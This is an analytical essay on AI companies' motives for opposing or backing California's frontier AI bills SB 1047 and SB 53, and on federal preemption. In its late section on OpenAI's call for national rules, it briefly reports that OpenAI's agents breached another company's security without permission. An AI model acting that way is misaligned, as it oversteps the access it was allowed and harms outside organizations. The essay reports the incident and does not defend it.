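SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek damages and punitive damages, and set no cap on either. The "critical harms" it was meant to prevent were those causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, thought liability was the real reason for the backlash. "Liability is alien to tech," he said in an article The Markup published, adding that the companies were afraid of being held to the standards that apply to most other products.

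Liability has a higher expected cost for a rich company because a company can lose only what it has. Suppose a model contributes to a catastrophe and a court orders its developer to pay $5 billion. A start-up with $200 million in assets loses all of it and goes bankrupt, while a company with $100 billion pays the whole sum. If the chance of such a judgment is one in a thousand each year, the expected annual cost is $200,000 for the start-up and $5 million for the large company, even though their models are equally dangerous.

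The large company probably also has more users, and each one is another opportunity for misuse. Its liability therefore grows with use, unlike the cost of writing a safety protocol. But more users also bring more revenue, so this burden grows in dollars but not necessarily as a share of income.

A wealthy parent company could not easily have escaped liability by putting its laboratory in a thinly funded subsidiary. The final text required courts to ignore corporate boundaries and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to avoid liability unreasonably and this would have frustrated recovery. That clause mattered more to a company like Google, whose parent, Alphabet, had money worth pursuing, than to a start-up with no parent.

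It is less clear how much of this liability was new. California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, and Lessig described the bill as partly writing that duty into statute. The final text also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill did add specific duties for a public prosecutor to enforce, and a court would have compared each company's precautions with its rivals'. Supporters who call the duty of care ordinary have to explain why companies would fear it so much. Gandhi's remark suggests one explanation, that the companies did not expect the ordinary rules to apply to them without a statute.

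The fines are a less convincing motive. They were capped at a percentage of what a developer had spent on computing to train the model, so they rose with the model's size. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the caps were $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The June 2024 version was harsher because it applied the percentage to the whole cost of developing the model except labor. But a 10 percent fine would have hurt a newcomer that had put most of its money into a single training run more than it would have hurt Google. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* says that a developer that failed to take reasonable care without enabling a critical harm faced only a court order, though the bill also allowed fines for lesser harms or an imminent threat to public safety.

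A court order could have cost a successful company more than a fine. If a developer earns $3 billion a year from a model, each month that an injunction keeps the model off the market costs it about $250 million in sales, before counting customers who switch to a competitor and stay there. A developer that has not yet launched its model would only be delayed. Because the Attorney General could ask for such an order before a disaster, enforcement could worry even a company that considered a catastrophe very unlikely.

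### Audits, shutdown and whistleblowers

A large company can pay a fixed audit fee more easily than a small one, but the audit report would have been most dangerous to companies with enough money to be worth suing. Under the final bill, the auditor would have described any noncompliance and assessed the company's internal controls. The company would have had to publish a redacted version of the report and give the Attorney General the full version on request. Auditors could have been fined for breaking the rules intentionally or recklessly, so even a friendly one would have had reason not to overlook problems.

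Wiener's August amendments made the audits start sooner but also made them less burdensome. Under the June amendments, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final bill required only a yearly review, so a company would not have had to wait for an auditor before each launch. Companies that release models often were probably better off with this version, even though the audits started sooner.

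Companies that run their models on their own servers can already turn them off, so the shutdown requirement probably involved little engineering for them, and their worry was more likely commercial. A large developer's customers build the model into their own products, and they might hesitate to do so if they thought the state could press the developer to shut it down. The bill also required a developer to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, a problem that arises only for a model that many people depend on.

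Lessig rejected this fear. He pointed out that the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down and to describe in writing when they would do so, but did not itself order any shutdown. He compared the capability to a circuit breaker, which makes people more willing to connect to an electrical grid. His argument is persuasive for a customer who thinks a runaway model is a real possibility, but a customer who worries that the developer's lawyers will be overcautious might still prefer a supplier not subject to these requirements.

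SB 1047 would also have imposed duties on Google as a seller of cloud computing. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer had bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The fines for these operators would have been small, at $50,000 for a first violation and no more than $10 million for a group of related ones. But Google would still have had to police its own customers, some of whom compete with it.

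Whistleblower protection exposes large companies to more risk because they have more people who can report them, and one complaint could have started an investigation into a company with billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI had particular reason for concern about such complaints. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left its governance team in 2024, told CalMatters in an article published by The Markup that he had witnessed a safety violation in 2022, when Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without approval. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. Vox also reported in 2024 that OpenAI had made departing staff agree not to criticize it or risk losing valuable stock. OpenAI said that it had since removed those terms and that its policy protected employees who raised concerns with government agencies.

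None of this proves that the whistleblower provisions were a motive for the opposition. Google, Meta and Microsoft barely mentioned them in their letters, which could mean that they did not care about the provisions, or that they disliked them but did not want to campaign against whistleblowers in public.

Anthropic's requests in July 2024 are better evidence that these costs mattered to a large developer. It asked lawmakers to cut back pre-harm enforcement and whistleblower protection and to allow more time for incident reports. It shared the bill's aims, so it had less reason to invent objections. But direct costs alone cannot have settled a company's position, because Anthropic would have faced the same audits, fines and lawsuits as OpenAI, yet it later concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

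### Meta and the copies it did not control

Meta had a burden that Google and OpenAI mostly avoided, because it published the weights of its Llama models. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer and repair a safeguard. Once Meta publishes a model, anyone can download it, remove its safeguards and run it where Meta cannot monitor it. The AI Alliance counted more than 600 modified versions of Llama 3 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the Los Angeles Times reported 20 million downloads by August 2024.

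None of those models was large enough for the bill to cover. Meta was concerned about future versions of Llama, and its costs depended on how the bill treated "derivatives", the copies and modified copies of a covered model. The main question was how much fine-tuning someone else had to do before their copy counted as a new model that Meta was no longer responsible for. Wiener and the Assembly committee changed this rule twice in 2024.

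| Version of SB 1047 | Fine-tuned copies that counted as derivatives of the original model | The limit for a model trained with 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June 18 hearing | Those fine-tuned with up to 25 percent of the original training compute | 2.5×10^26 operations |
| Committee amendments of June 18 | Those fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations | 3×10^25 operations |
| As passed in August | Those fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million | 3×10^25 operations |

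The first change made little difference for a model just above the 10^26 threshold, because a quarter of the original compute was already 2.5×10^25 operations. For a model ten times as large, it cut the limit by almost nine-tenths. This helped Meta only if others fine-tuned its models on an enormous scale, which very few could afford.

The June committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning with nearly a third of the compute used to train it, as the standard required. It wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures that the committee cited, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. In its own guidance, OpenAI said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times less text, could begin to change a model's behavior.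 A stranger could therefore change how a model behaved with far less compute than the amount at which responsibility passed to the stranger.

The committee also made original developers expressly responsible for derivatives as well as for the models themselves, partly because a developer could otherwise have copied its own model onto other machines and called the copy an exempt derivative. It addressed the fine-tuning problem by letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027.

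The August amendments reduced the burden further. They adopted the milder standard of reasonable care, and their literal definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3×10^25 operations. Falling computing prices would have left more fine-tuned copies outside that definition. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 cost $30 million. Once prices had fallen by two-thirds, no fine-tuning within the limit would have cost more than $10 million, so no fine-tuned copy would have counted as a derivative unless the state changed the limit. It is unclear whether Wiener meant to relieve original developers to that extent. They would still have been responsible for unmodified copies and for copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning.

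Besides making the complaint about open-source providers, Rob Sherman had written in Meta's June letter to Wiener that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. This was a reasonable objection in 2024, and Anthropic made a similar one. But the lack of benchmarks affects every developer, while the inability to supervise copies affects those that publish weights.

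Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) also made Meta's second point. They wrote to Wiener on August 8 that the bill, as it then stood, would harm the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models. The three organizations compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They argued that a developer would find it difficult or impossible to identify tests that gave reasonable assurance about derivatives, and they wanted each party's responsibility to depend on its ability to prevent harm. They praised CalCompute but asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", firmer limits on the Frontier Model Division, and a broader definition of open source.

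A week later Wiener's amendments removed both the phrase and the division. The organizations had also asked for changes to the bill's fundamental structure, which they did not get. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), Mozilla said it was still "deeply concerned" after the Legislature passed the bill, partly because it expected the bill to concentrate AI further in a few large companies. Mozilla has spent decades competing with such companies, so it had little reason to protect Meta. Its position makes it more likely that the burden on open developers was real, and not just a claim that helped Meta's lobbying.

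The word-processor comparison is less convincing because a ransom note is just as easy to type in another program, whereas the bill concerned models that might give a would-be attacker abilities he could not easily get elsewhere. In a more relevant example, Alexander asked whether it would make sense to regulate al-Qaeda instead of Meta if Meta trained a future Llama model and al-Qaeda fine-tuned it for terrorism. In that case, the original developer may be the only party that a law can reach.

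Lessig's essay of August 30 replied to members of Congress who, like Mozilla, had complained that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone misused its technology downstream. Lessig argued that this was wrong because misuse alone created no liability. The developer also had to have failed to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Open-source licenses usually disclaim responsibility for ordinary economic losses, and he accepted that this often made sense, but he saw no good reason to extend the exemption to mass casualties. He added that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled.

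Lessig was right that the members of Congress had misdescribed the bill. But the duty of care he quoted expressly included derivatives, and he did not settle what reasonable care requires of a company that cannot take a model back. Google could release a risky model behind filters and tighten them later. If outsiders could cheaply strip the safeguards from a published model, Meta might have had to make the model itself incapable of serious harm or keep the weights private. The bill could therefore have ruled out Meta's way of releasing a model that was close to being capable of serious harm while permitting Google's, though the difference would not have mattered for a harmless model.

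Supporters may regard this as the bill working properly, since a dangerous model is harder to contain after publication, but it would still have been a cost to Meta. Wiener did not intend to end open publication, and he told an audience at Y Combinator, "I support open source," according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Even so, Meta could respond to legal uncertainty by withholding a model. In a letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release advanced multimodal systems (which handle images or sound as well as text) in Europe.

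In public, Meta talked at least as much about other people's costs as its own. Sherman warned that the bill would close off an important way for start-ups to compete. Lovely reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that without open-source AI, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." Taken at face value, these statements count against the idea that Meta was protecting itself. But start-ups would have suffered because Meta and others stopped publishing models, so the harm to them depended on the burden on Meta. Meta could have been protecting itself and also been right about the harm to start-ups, which made a more sympathetic example.

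Lovely also pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz, which claimed to speak for "little tech", had invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent company. People who argue on behalf of small companies may therefore still have a stake in large ones.

### The cheaper bill

SB 53 tests this view because it removed or reduced nearly all of these costs. It created no new liability for harm, capped fines at $1 million, dropped the audit and shutdown requirements, and protected fewer whistleblowers. It also set no standard that a published model had to meet. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only had to say whether and how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks. If companies opposed SB 1047 because of their own costs, they should have objected much less to SB 53, and Meta's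 position should have changed a lot, because SB 53 imposed no duty of care over other people's copies of its models.

Meta softened its position, calling SB 1047 hard to fix but SB 53 a positive step. It praised SB 53 only after the vote, but it had never praised SB 1047. Google registered as "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047 and registered no position on SB 53. Both changes would be expected if the companies were avoiding costs of their own.

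OpenAI fits this view less well. It still objected in August 2025, when it asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European frameworks instead. Avoiding duplicate paperwork saves money, and the request was much milder than its "OPPOSE" of the previous year, as we would expect if OpenAI was avoiding costs. But the bill's requirements were roughly the same for OpenAI, Google and Meta, so their cost does not explain why OpenAI was the one that wrote to the governor. Its reasons probably included a preference about who should regulate it.

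The trade associations are a bigger problem for this view. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added compulsory audits to SB 53 and approved it 9–0 over the industry's renewed objections, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). By September Wiener had removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold and cut the fines, but the official list of opponents had grown. Some groups may have registered late. Others may have feared that a mild law would become the basis for a stricter one in California or a model for other states. Avoiding the cost of such later laws fits the own-cost view, but counting it makes the view much harder to disprove, because a company could then have a selfish reason to oppose a bill that cost it nothing.

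## The view that the opponents wanted federal rules instead of state ones

OpenAI told Wiener that it opposed SB 1047 because the federal government, not a state, should regulate frontier AI. If it meant this, it could have opposed the bill while still wanting regulation. But a company that wanted no rules at all would also have a good reason to say this.

### Why a company would prefer Washington

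The usual reason for preferring federal rules is that one set is cheaper to follow than fifty. Even mild laws become expensive if each state has its own definitions, forms and deadlines. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in 2025, gave them 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. SB 53's heavier duties also depend on a company's revenue, while that version of the RAISE Act covered companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing.

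These differences are a nuisance, but a developer could meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. Conflicting requirements are worse. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who runs the trade association CCIA, has complained of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Frontier safety laws have not conflicted in this way so far. A company also trains a model once for all its customers, so it can usually follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. A patchwork of state laws is therefore probably less of a burden for frontier safety than for most other kinds of AI regulation.

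Another reason for federal rules is that judging whether a model would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon can require classified information and specialists whom few states employ. This matters a great deal if the government tests models itself, but much less if the law only requires companies to test their own and publish the results.

The least flattering reason to prefer federal rules is the hope that none will pass. Suppose a state law and a federal law would each cost a company $10 million a year. If Congress has a one-in-five chance of acting, leaving the matter to Congress cuts the company's expected cost to $2 million. The company would save money even if the federal law were four times as expensive, because its expected cost would be $8 million. So a company risks little by saying that it prefers federal regulation while Congress seems unlikely to pass any.

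### OpenAI's letter on SB 1047

Jason Kwon's best argument, in the letter OpenAI sent Wiener in August 2024, was about national security. The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but put state officials in charge. Kwon thought the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defense and intelligence agencies were better equipped to handle these risks. He also warned that states would compete with the federal government for a small pool of experts.

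The argument only partly fits the amended bill. The state would have needed some experts to set thresholds and write audit rules, but not a weapons laboratory, because developers would have tested their own models. The bill also covered cyberattacks and autonomous crime, and state prosecutors routinely handle crime.

Kwon also argued that a federal framework would help the United States compete with China and share its technology with allies. He wrote that the balance between open and closed models was tied to export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters. This argument has some merit, because SB 1047 might have discouraged companies from publishing large models, and one state would then have made that choice for the whole country.

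His warning that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California is weaker. SB 1047 defined developers by the models they trained, not by where they were based, so moving to another state would not by itself have exempted a company.

Kwon's last argument was that the federal government was already acting. He cited three international declarations, the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI. Besides the bill on the U.S. AI Safety Institute, he named two others that OpenAI supported, one to widen access to research computing and one to fund AI education. Of these, only the executive order required frontier developers to report anything, so the federal framework Kwon preferred to SB 1047 contained almost no binding requirements when he wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025,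 five months after the letter.

The day after Kwon's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument to the governor, writing in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill was premature and "would duplicate the federal efforts". Congress had not passed a frontier safety law that the bill could duplicate.

### Wiener's reply

Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His claim is nearly right. Kwon did mention the safety protocols, enforcement by the Attorney General, and the board, but he objected to a state being in charge of them and did not say that any requirement was too strict, too vague or impossible to meet.

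Wiener overstated OpenAI's position when he added that the company had acknowledged the bill's core provisions as "reasonable and implementable". Kwon wrote only that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", and a company can support a bill's intent while thinking the bill won't work.

The missing criticism doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere, because someone who thinks a state shouldn't regulate a subject has no reason to suggest better wording. But without specific objections from OpenAI, Wiener had nothing to negotiate with the company. Anthropic had given lawmakers a long list of changes, and Wiener accepted many of them. OpenAI could have done the same, since it had talked to his staff for months.

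Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally regulate frontier AI but doubted that it would, and more than two years later it had still not passed a frontier safety law. He pointed out that if California had applied OpenAI's reasoning to data privacy, it would never have passed its privacy law, and Californians would have had no protection. This is a good answer to Kwon's comparison of AI with the internet, which Kwon said the federal government primarily regulates.

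### The request on SB 53

On August 11, 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI did not name SB 53, but it asked California to treat frontier developers as compliant with "its state requirements" if they had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

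These two alternatives were far from equal. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Lehane wrote that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI's commitment to CAISI was to have its models evaluated for capabilities relevant to national security. Those evaluations could be more thorough than anything SB 53 required, but Lehane mentioned no duty to publish a safety framework, report incidents to the authorities or protect whistleblowers. Under his wording, a company could have replaced all of those duties by signing a voluntary testing agreement, whether or not it then did what it had promised.

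Lehane also argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would gain from rules that burdened their American competitors. On this argument, the rules would raise OpenAI's costs relative to its rivals', which is the reverse of what the theory describes. But a Chinese company that ignores California's law might well ignore a federal one too, so the argument is more about regulation in general than about state laws.

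He also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers. In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." An incumbent trying to burden start-ups would not ask for this, so the request counts against the entrant version of the thesis. But OpenAI gave up nothing by asking, because the bill already treated smaller developers more lightly.

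The final law gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are substantially similar to SB 53's standards or stricter, and large developers can then use them as a safe harbor. The office doesn't have to designate any. The provision is part of the rules on incident reporting, so it would probably save a developer from reporting the same incident twice but would not replace the safety framework.

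The European code doesn't qualify because it isn't federal, and a private agreement with CAISI doesn't qualify either. The Legislature also made qualifying depend on how strong the federal rule is, whereas OpenAI wanted a signature to be enough. A developer can still reuse much of its European paperwork, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that each framework must describe how the company incorporates national and international standards.

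After Newsom signed the law, Lehane still objected to "a patchwork of state or local regulations", as quoted in *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*. California was then the only state with a law specifically on frontier AI safety, so Lehane was predicting a patchwork.

### The preemption fight

Federal preemption is a better test than either letter because it makes companies choose what, if anything, should replace state law. A company that wants one set of rules should be willing to name the duties it would accept in a federal law, while a company that wants no rules should be happy to see state laws go even if nothing replaces them.

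| Proposal | A company that wants one set of rules | A company that wants none |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state laws, with nothing in their place | Should hold out for a federal standard | Should support it |
| Federal law with real duties that replaces state laws | Should support it | Should support it only if it is weaker than the state laws or unlikely to pass |
| Federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing | Should have doubts | Should oppose it |
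| State bill that copies another state's law | Should tolerate it | Should oppose it |

The first case was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans in Congress put into a budget bill in 2025. It would have blocked those laws without creating a federal standard. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

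Google, Meta and OpenAI favored preemption that year, and lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon pressed for it. Google wanted a light federal framework along with it. Anthropic was the exception and opposed the moratorium. State laws are the main reason industry asks Congress for a national law, and a ten-year ban would have removed that pressure, though someone could have supported the moratorium in the belief that Congress would act more easily if states weren't regulating AI. OpenAI sent its letter on recognizing federal and European frameworks six weeks after the moratorium failed, when it could no longer expect Congress to stop SB 53.

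After the Senate refused to limit state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge those laws. It also denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws were "onerous". The order could not cancel a state law by itself. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the president had no authority to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

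The order is little help in judging most developers' positions, because it required nothing of them. xAI took the clearest stand against a state law in this period by suing over Colorado's AI Act, which the Justice Department also challenged. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a milder law based on notices. The original act mainly addressed discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the suit is weak evidence of what Musk thought about frontier safety. But it shows that his company was not content to leave AI regulation to the states.

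The administration wanted more than uniform rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on frontier AI and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill, which died in the Utah Senate, used the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue line and 15-day reporting period as SB 53, so it would have added very little to a patchwork of state rules.

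Congress has come closer to the second kind of proposal in the table. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on how companies build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision, while leaving most state rules on how people use AI in place. The preemption provision drew the most opposition, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026). In all, 203 state lawmakers wrote against it.

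Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 does not require audits, so a large developer that backed this bill would be accepting heavier duties in exchange for a single set of rules. Its support for the bill would be much better evidence that it wanted uniform rules than support for the moratorium.

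The developers have not given the bill that kind of clear support. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on July 15, a week before the FRONTIER Act appeared, called the work in Congress "a productive step forward" and many of its provisions worthy of support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits, but he was speaking in general terms. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising the bill, and CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, was not among them. Schruers told a Washington panel in December that the industry wanted a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake."

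In November Trahan proposed turning the bill's preemption clause into a minimum standard, so that more protective state laws would survive. Companies' reactions to this version would be a poor test of their motives, because a company that sincerely wants uniform rules could oppose it for leaving different laws in different states.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He had not agreed to her changes by December 1, and her office had not published the full text. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will probably decide what happens to the bill.

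Meta seems the least likely of the large developers to have wanted uniform rules. When the EU offered one code for its whole market, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta may have had good objections to the text, but a company that mainly wanted to deal with one regulator instead of many would probably have accepted some bad drafting.

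### OpenAI's call for national rules

OpenAI's position changed considerably in 2026. In June, its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) set out a federal framework that would build on the frontier laws states had passed. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before their release, but did not want regulators to decide whether a company could release them. The evaluations would give regulators less power than the license Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023, but they would be a binding duty, which OpenAI's 2024 letter had not offered.

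The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, thought the plan's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depended on prerequisites that OpenAI had not spelled out. If Congress adopted such a plan and the law displaced state rules immediately, but its own requirements had to wait for test standards and qualified auditors, developers could spend years without either set of rules in force.

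On September 9, 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the rules should include common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and shared measures of progress toward AI systems that improve themselves. He wanted them to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, but not to start-ups, small developers or most open models. He also wanted companies to notify any organization whose security their models had breached without permission. OpenAI's own agents had breached Hugging Face's security in this way in July.

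The call went beyond a general preference for federal rules, because Lehane also wrote that states should "continue to move to fill the vacuum" until Congress acted. In August, OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and it now endorsed four more California bills. Lehane calls this approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws and Congress later turns them into a national standard. A company that wanted no rules would have little reason to help create a national standard this way. The approach fits a company that wants uniform rules and no longer expects Congress to write them first.

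There are reasons to be skeptical of OpenAI's call for federal rules. Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned but didn't endorse a particular bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) pointed out that well-resourced laboratories already did everything on his list, so the rules would be easy for OpenAI and expensive for a smaller company. The exemption for small developers addresses much of this concern, though a company that had just reached the frontier would still have to catch up. The article also noted that OpenAI had said nothing about a proposal by Florida's attorney general to let the state suspend an AI company's operations there. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigns against state AI rules. He was using his own money,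 and the company may not share his position.

Lehane's account of OpenAI's past views is less reliable than his account of its current ones. He wrote that OpenAI "has supported California's SB 53", but in August 2025 it had asked for a way around the state's requirements, and it was not among the bill's registered supporters that September. He was more candid about the four new bills, admitting that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of them before it changed its mind because of recent jumps in capability.

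The September call is therefore decent evidence that OpenAI wanted binding federal rules in 2026, but poor evidence that it wanted them when it opposed SB 1047. Between those dates, its models became much more capable, its agents attacked another company, and three states passed frontier safety laws. The federal measures it offered in place of the bill in August 2024 would have cost it almost nothing, and in August 2025 it proposed that a voluntary agreement should count as obeying the law. A company that sincerely preferred federal regulation could have taken both positions, but so could one that was content to wait for it.

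## Other reasons for Anthropic's and Musk's support

A company can back a rule that covers itself without wanting to hurt its competitors. Anthropic may have believed that AI could soon help people cause mass casualties. It may have wanted a reputation for caution, or a law requiring every developer to take precautions that none could keep up alone. Under the peer version of the thesis, by contrast, Anthropic stood to gain because complying would cost OpenAI, Google and Meta more. Musk's reasons are harder to establish because his public case for SB 1047 was only a few sentences long.

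### Belief in the danger

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that its work with biodefense and cybersecurity experts suggested that AI might be seriously misused "in as little as 1-3 years". Amodei, who signed the letter, called catastrophic risks the most serious problem AI raised and the one the market was least likely to handle by itself. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle these risks, since they were national security matters, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He suggested that California could draw on federal expertise by using guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

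OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day, also stressing federal expertise in national security, and concluded that California should stay out. How soon a company expects danger could explain much of that difference, because waiting for Congress is much riskier if the danger is three years away than if it is fifteen years away.

Anthropic has also spent money acting on this belief. In May 2025, when no California law required it, the company put stricter safeguards on some of its models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it could no longer make a strong argument that the biological risk was low, but could not show that it was high, and that it had acted as a precaution. It described the cost as reasonable. These safeguards are better evidence of belief than a letter to a governor, though a company that cared only about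 its image might have added them too.

A believer in catastrophic risk could also have had reason to be lukewarm about SB 1047. Amodei wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to the field was for people to associate catastrophic-risk regulation with "burdensome or illogical rules". Someone who expects to need stricter laws later should worry about a clumsy first one. But the same reasoning can justify objecting to almost any provision that costs the company money. In July 2024, Anthropic asked lawmakers for narrower whistleblower protection and more time to report incidents, which any cost-conscious company would want. Anthropic probably wanted some law because it believed in the risk, but ordinary business caution explains some of the changes it wanted.

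### A reputation for safety

A reputation for caution could help Anthropic hire researchers who worry about AI, get officials to listen to it, and sell to businesses that don't want their chatbot to embarrass them.

The hiring benefit is the easiest to believe. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. But one well-known recruit proves little about the others. He also moved before Anthropic had said anything formal about SB 1047, so any reputation that attracted him did not come from its position on the bill.

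The reputation has both helped and hurt Anthropic with officials. It gave Anthropic influence over Wiener's amendments, but the company's support for state regulation also helped provoke David Sacks of the White House into accusing it of regulatory capture. Few companies choose a supplier for its positions on legislation, so any effect on sales was probably small.

Endorsing a safety bill sets a company apart from its competitors, but if the bill becomes law, the competitors have to publish safety frameworks too, and the company stands out less. A developer that cared only about its image would therefore do best by loudly endorsing a bill that failed. Anthropic had that chance with SB 1047 in 2024, but it wrote a letter so hedged that people still argue about whether it was support. Its plain endorsement of SB 53 fits the reputational motive better, because the bill required little that Anthropic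 wasn't already doing.

### Why a company might ask to be bound

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it argued that without the law, competition might push developers to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs. By this argument, voluntary safety spending is unstable because a company that spends alone falls behind, even though each company would like everybody to spend.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose two AI companies would each earn 10 before any safety costs or accidents, and running a safety program costs 2. If only one company runs a program, the other releases its products sooner and takes 4 of the first company's earnings. Each missing program also makes a disaster more likely, and the expected damage, including public anger at the whole industry, costs each company 3, whichever of them is responsible.

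| | B spends on safety | B cuts its program |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends on safety** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 1, B earns 11 |
| **A cuts its program** | A earns 11, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B spends, A earns 11 by cutting and only 8 by spending. If B cuts, A earns 4 by cutting and only 1 by spending. A therefore cuts regardless of what B does. B reasons the same way, so both earn 4 when each could have earned 8. A public promise by A to keep spending doesn't help, because B would still cut and leave A with 1.

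A law can fix this if the penalty for cutting is more than 3. With a penalty of 4, if B spends, A earns 7 by cutting and 8 by spending. If B cuts, A earns 0 by cutting and 1 by spending. Both companies therefore spend and earn 8 without paying the penalty, so each has a selfish reason to support a law that restricts it.

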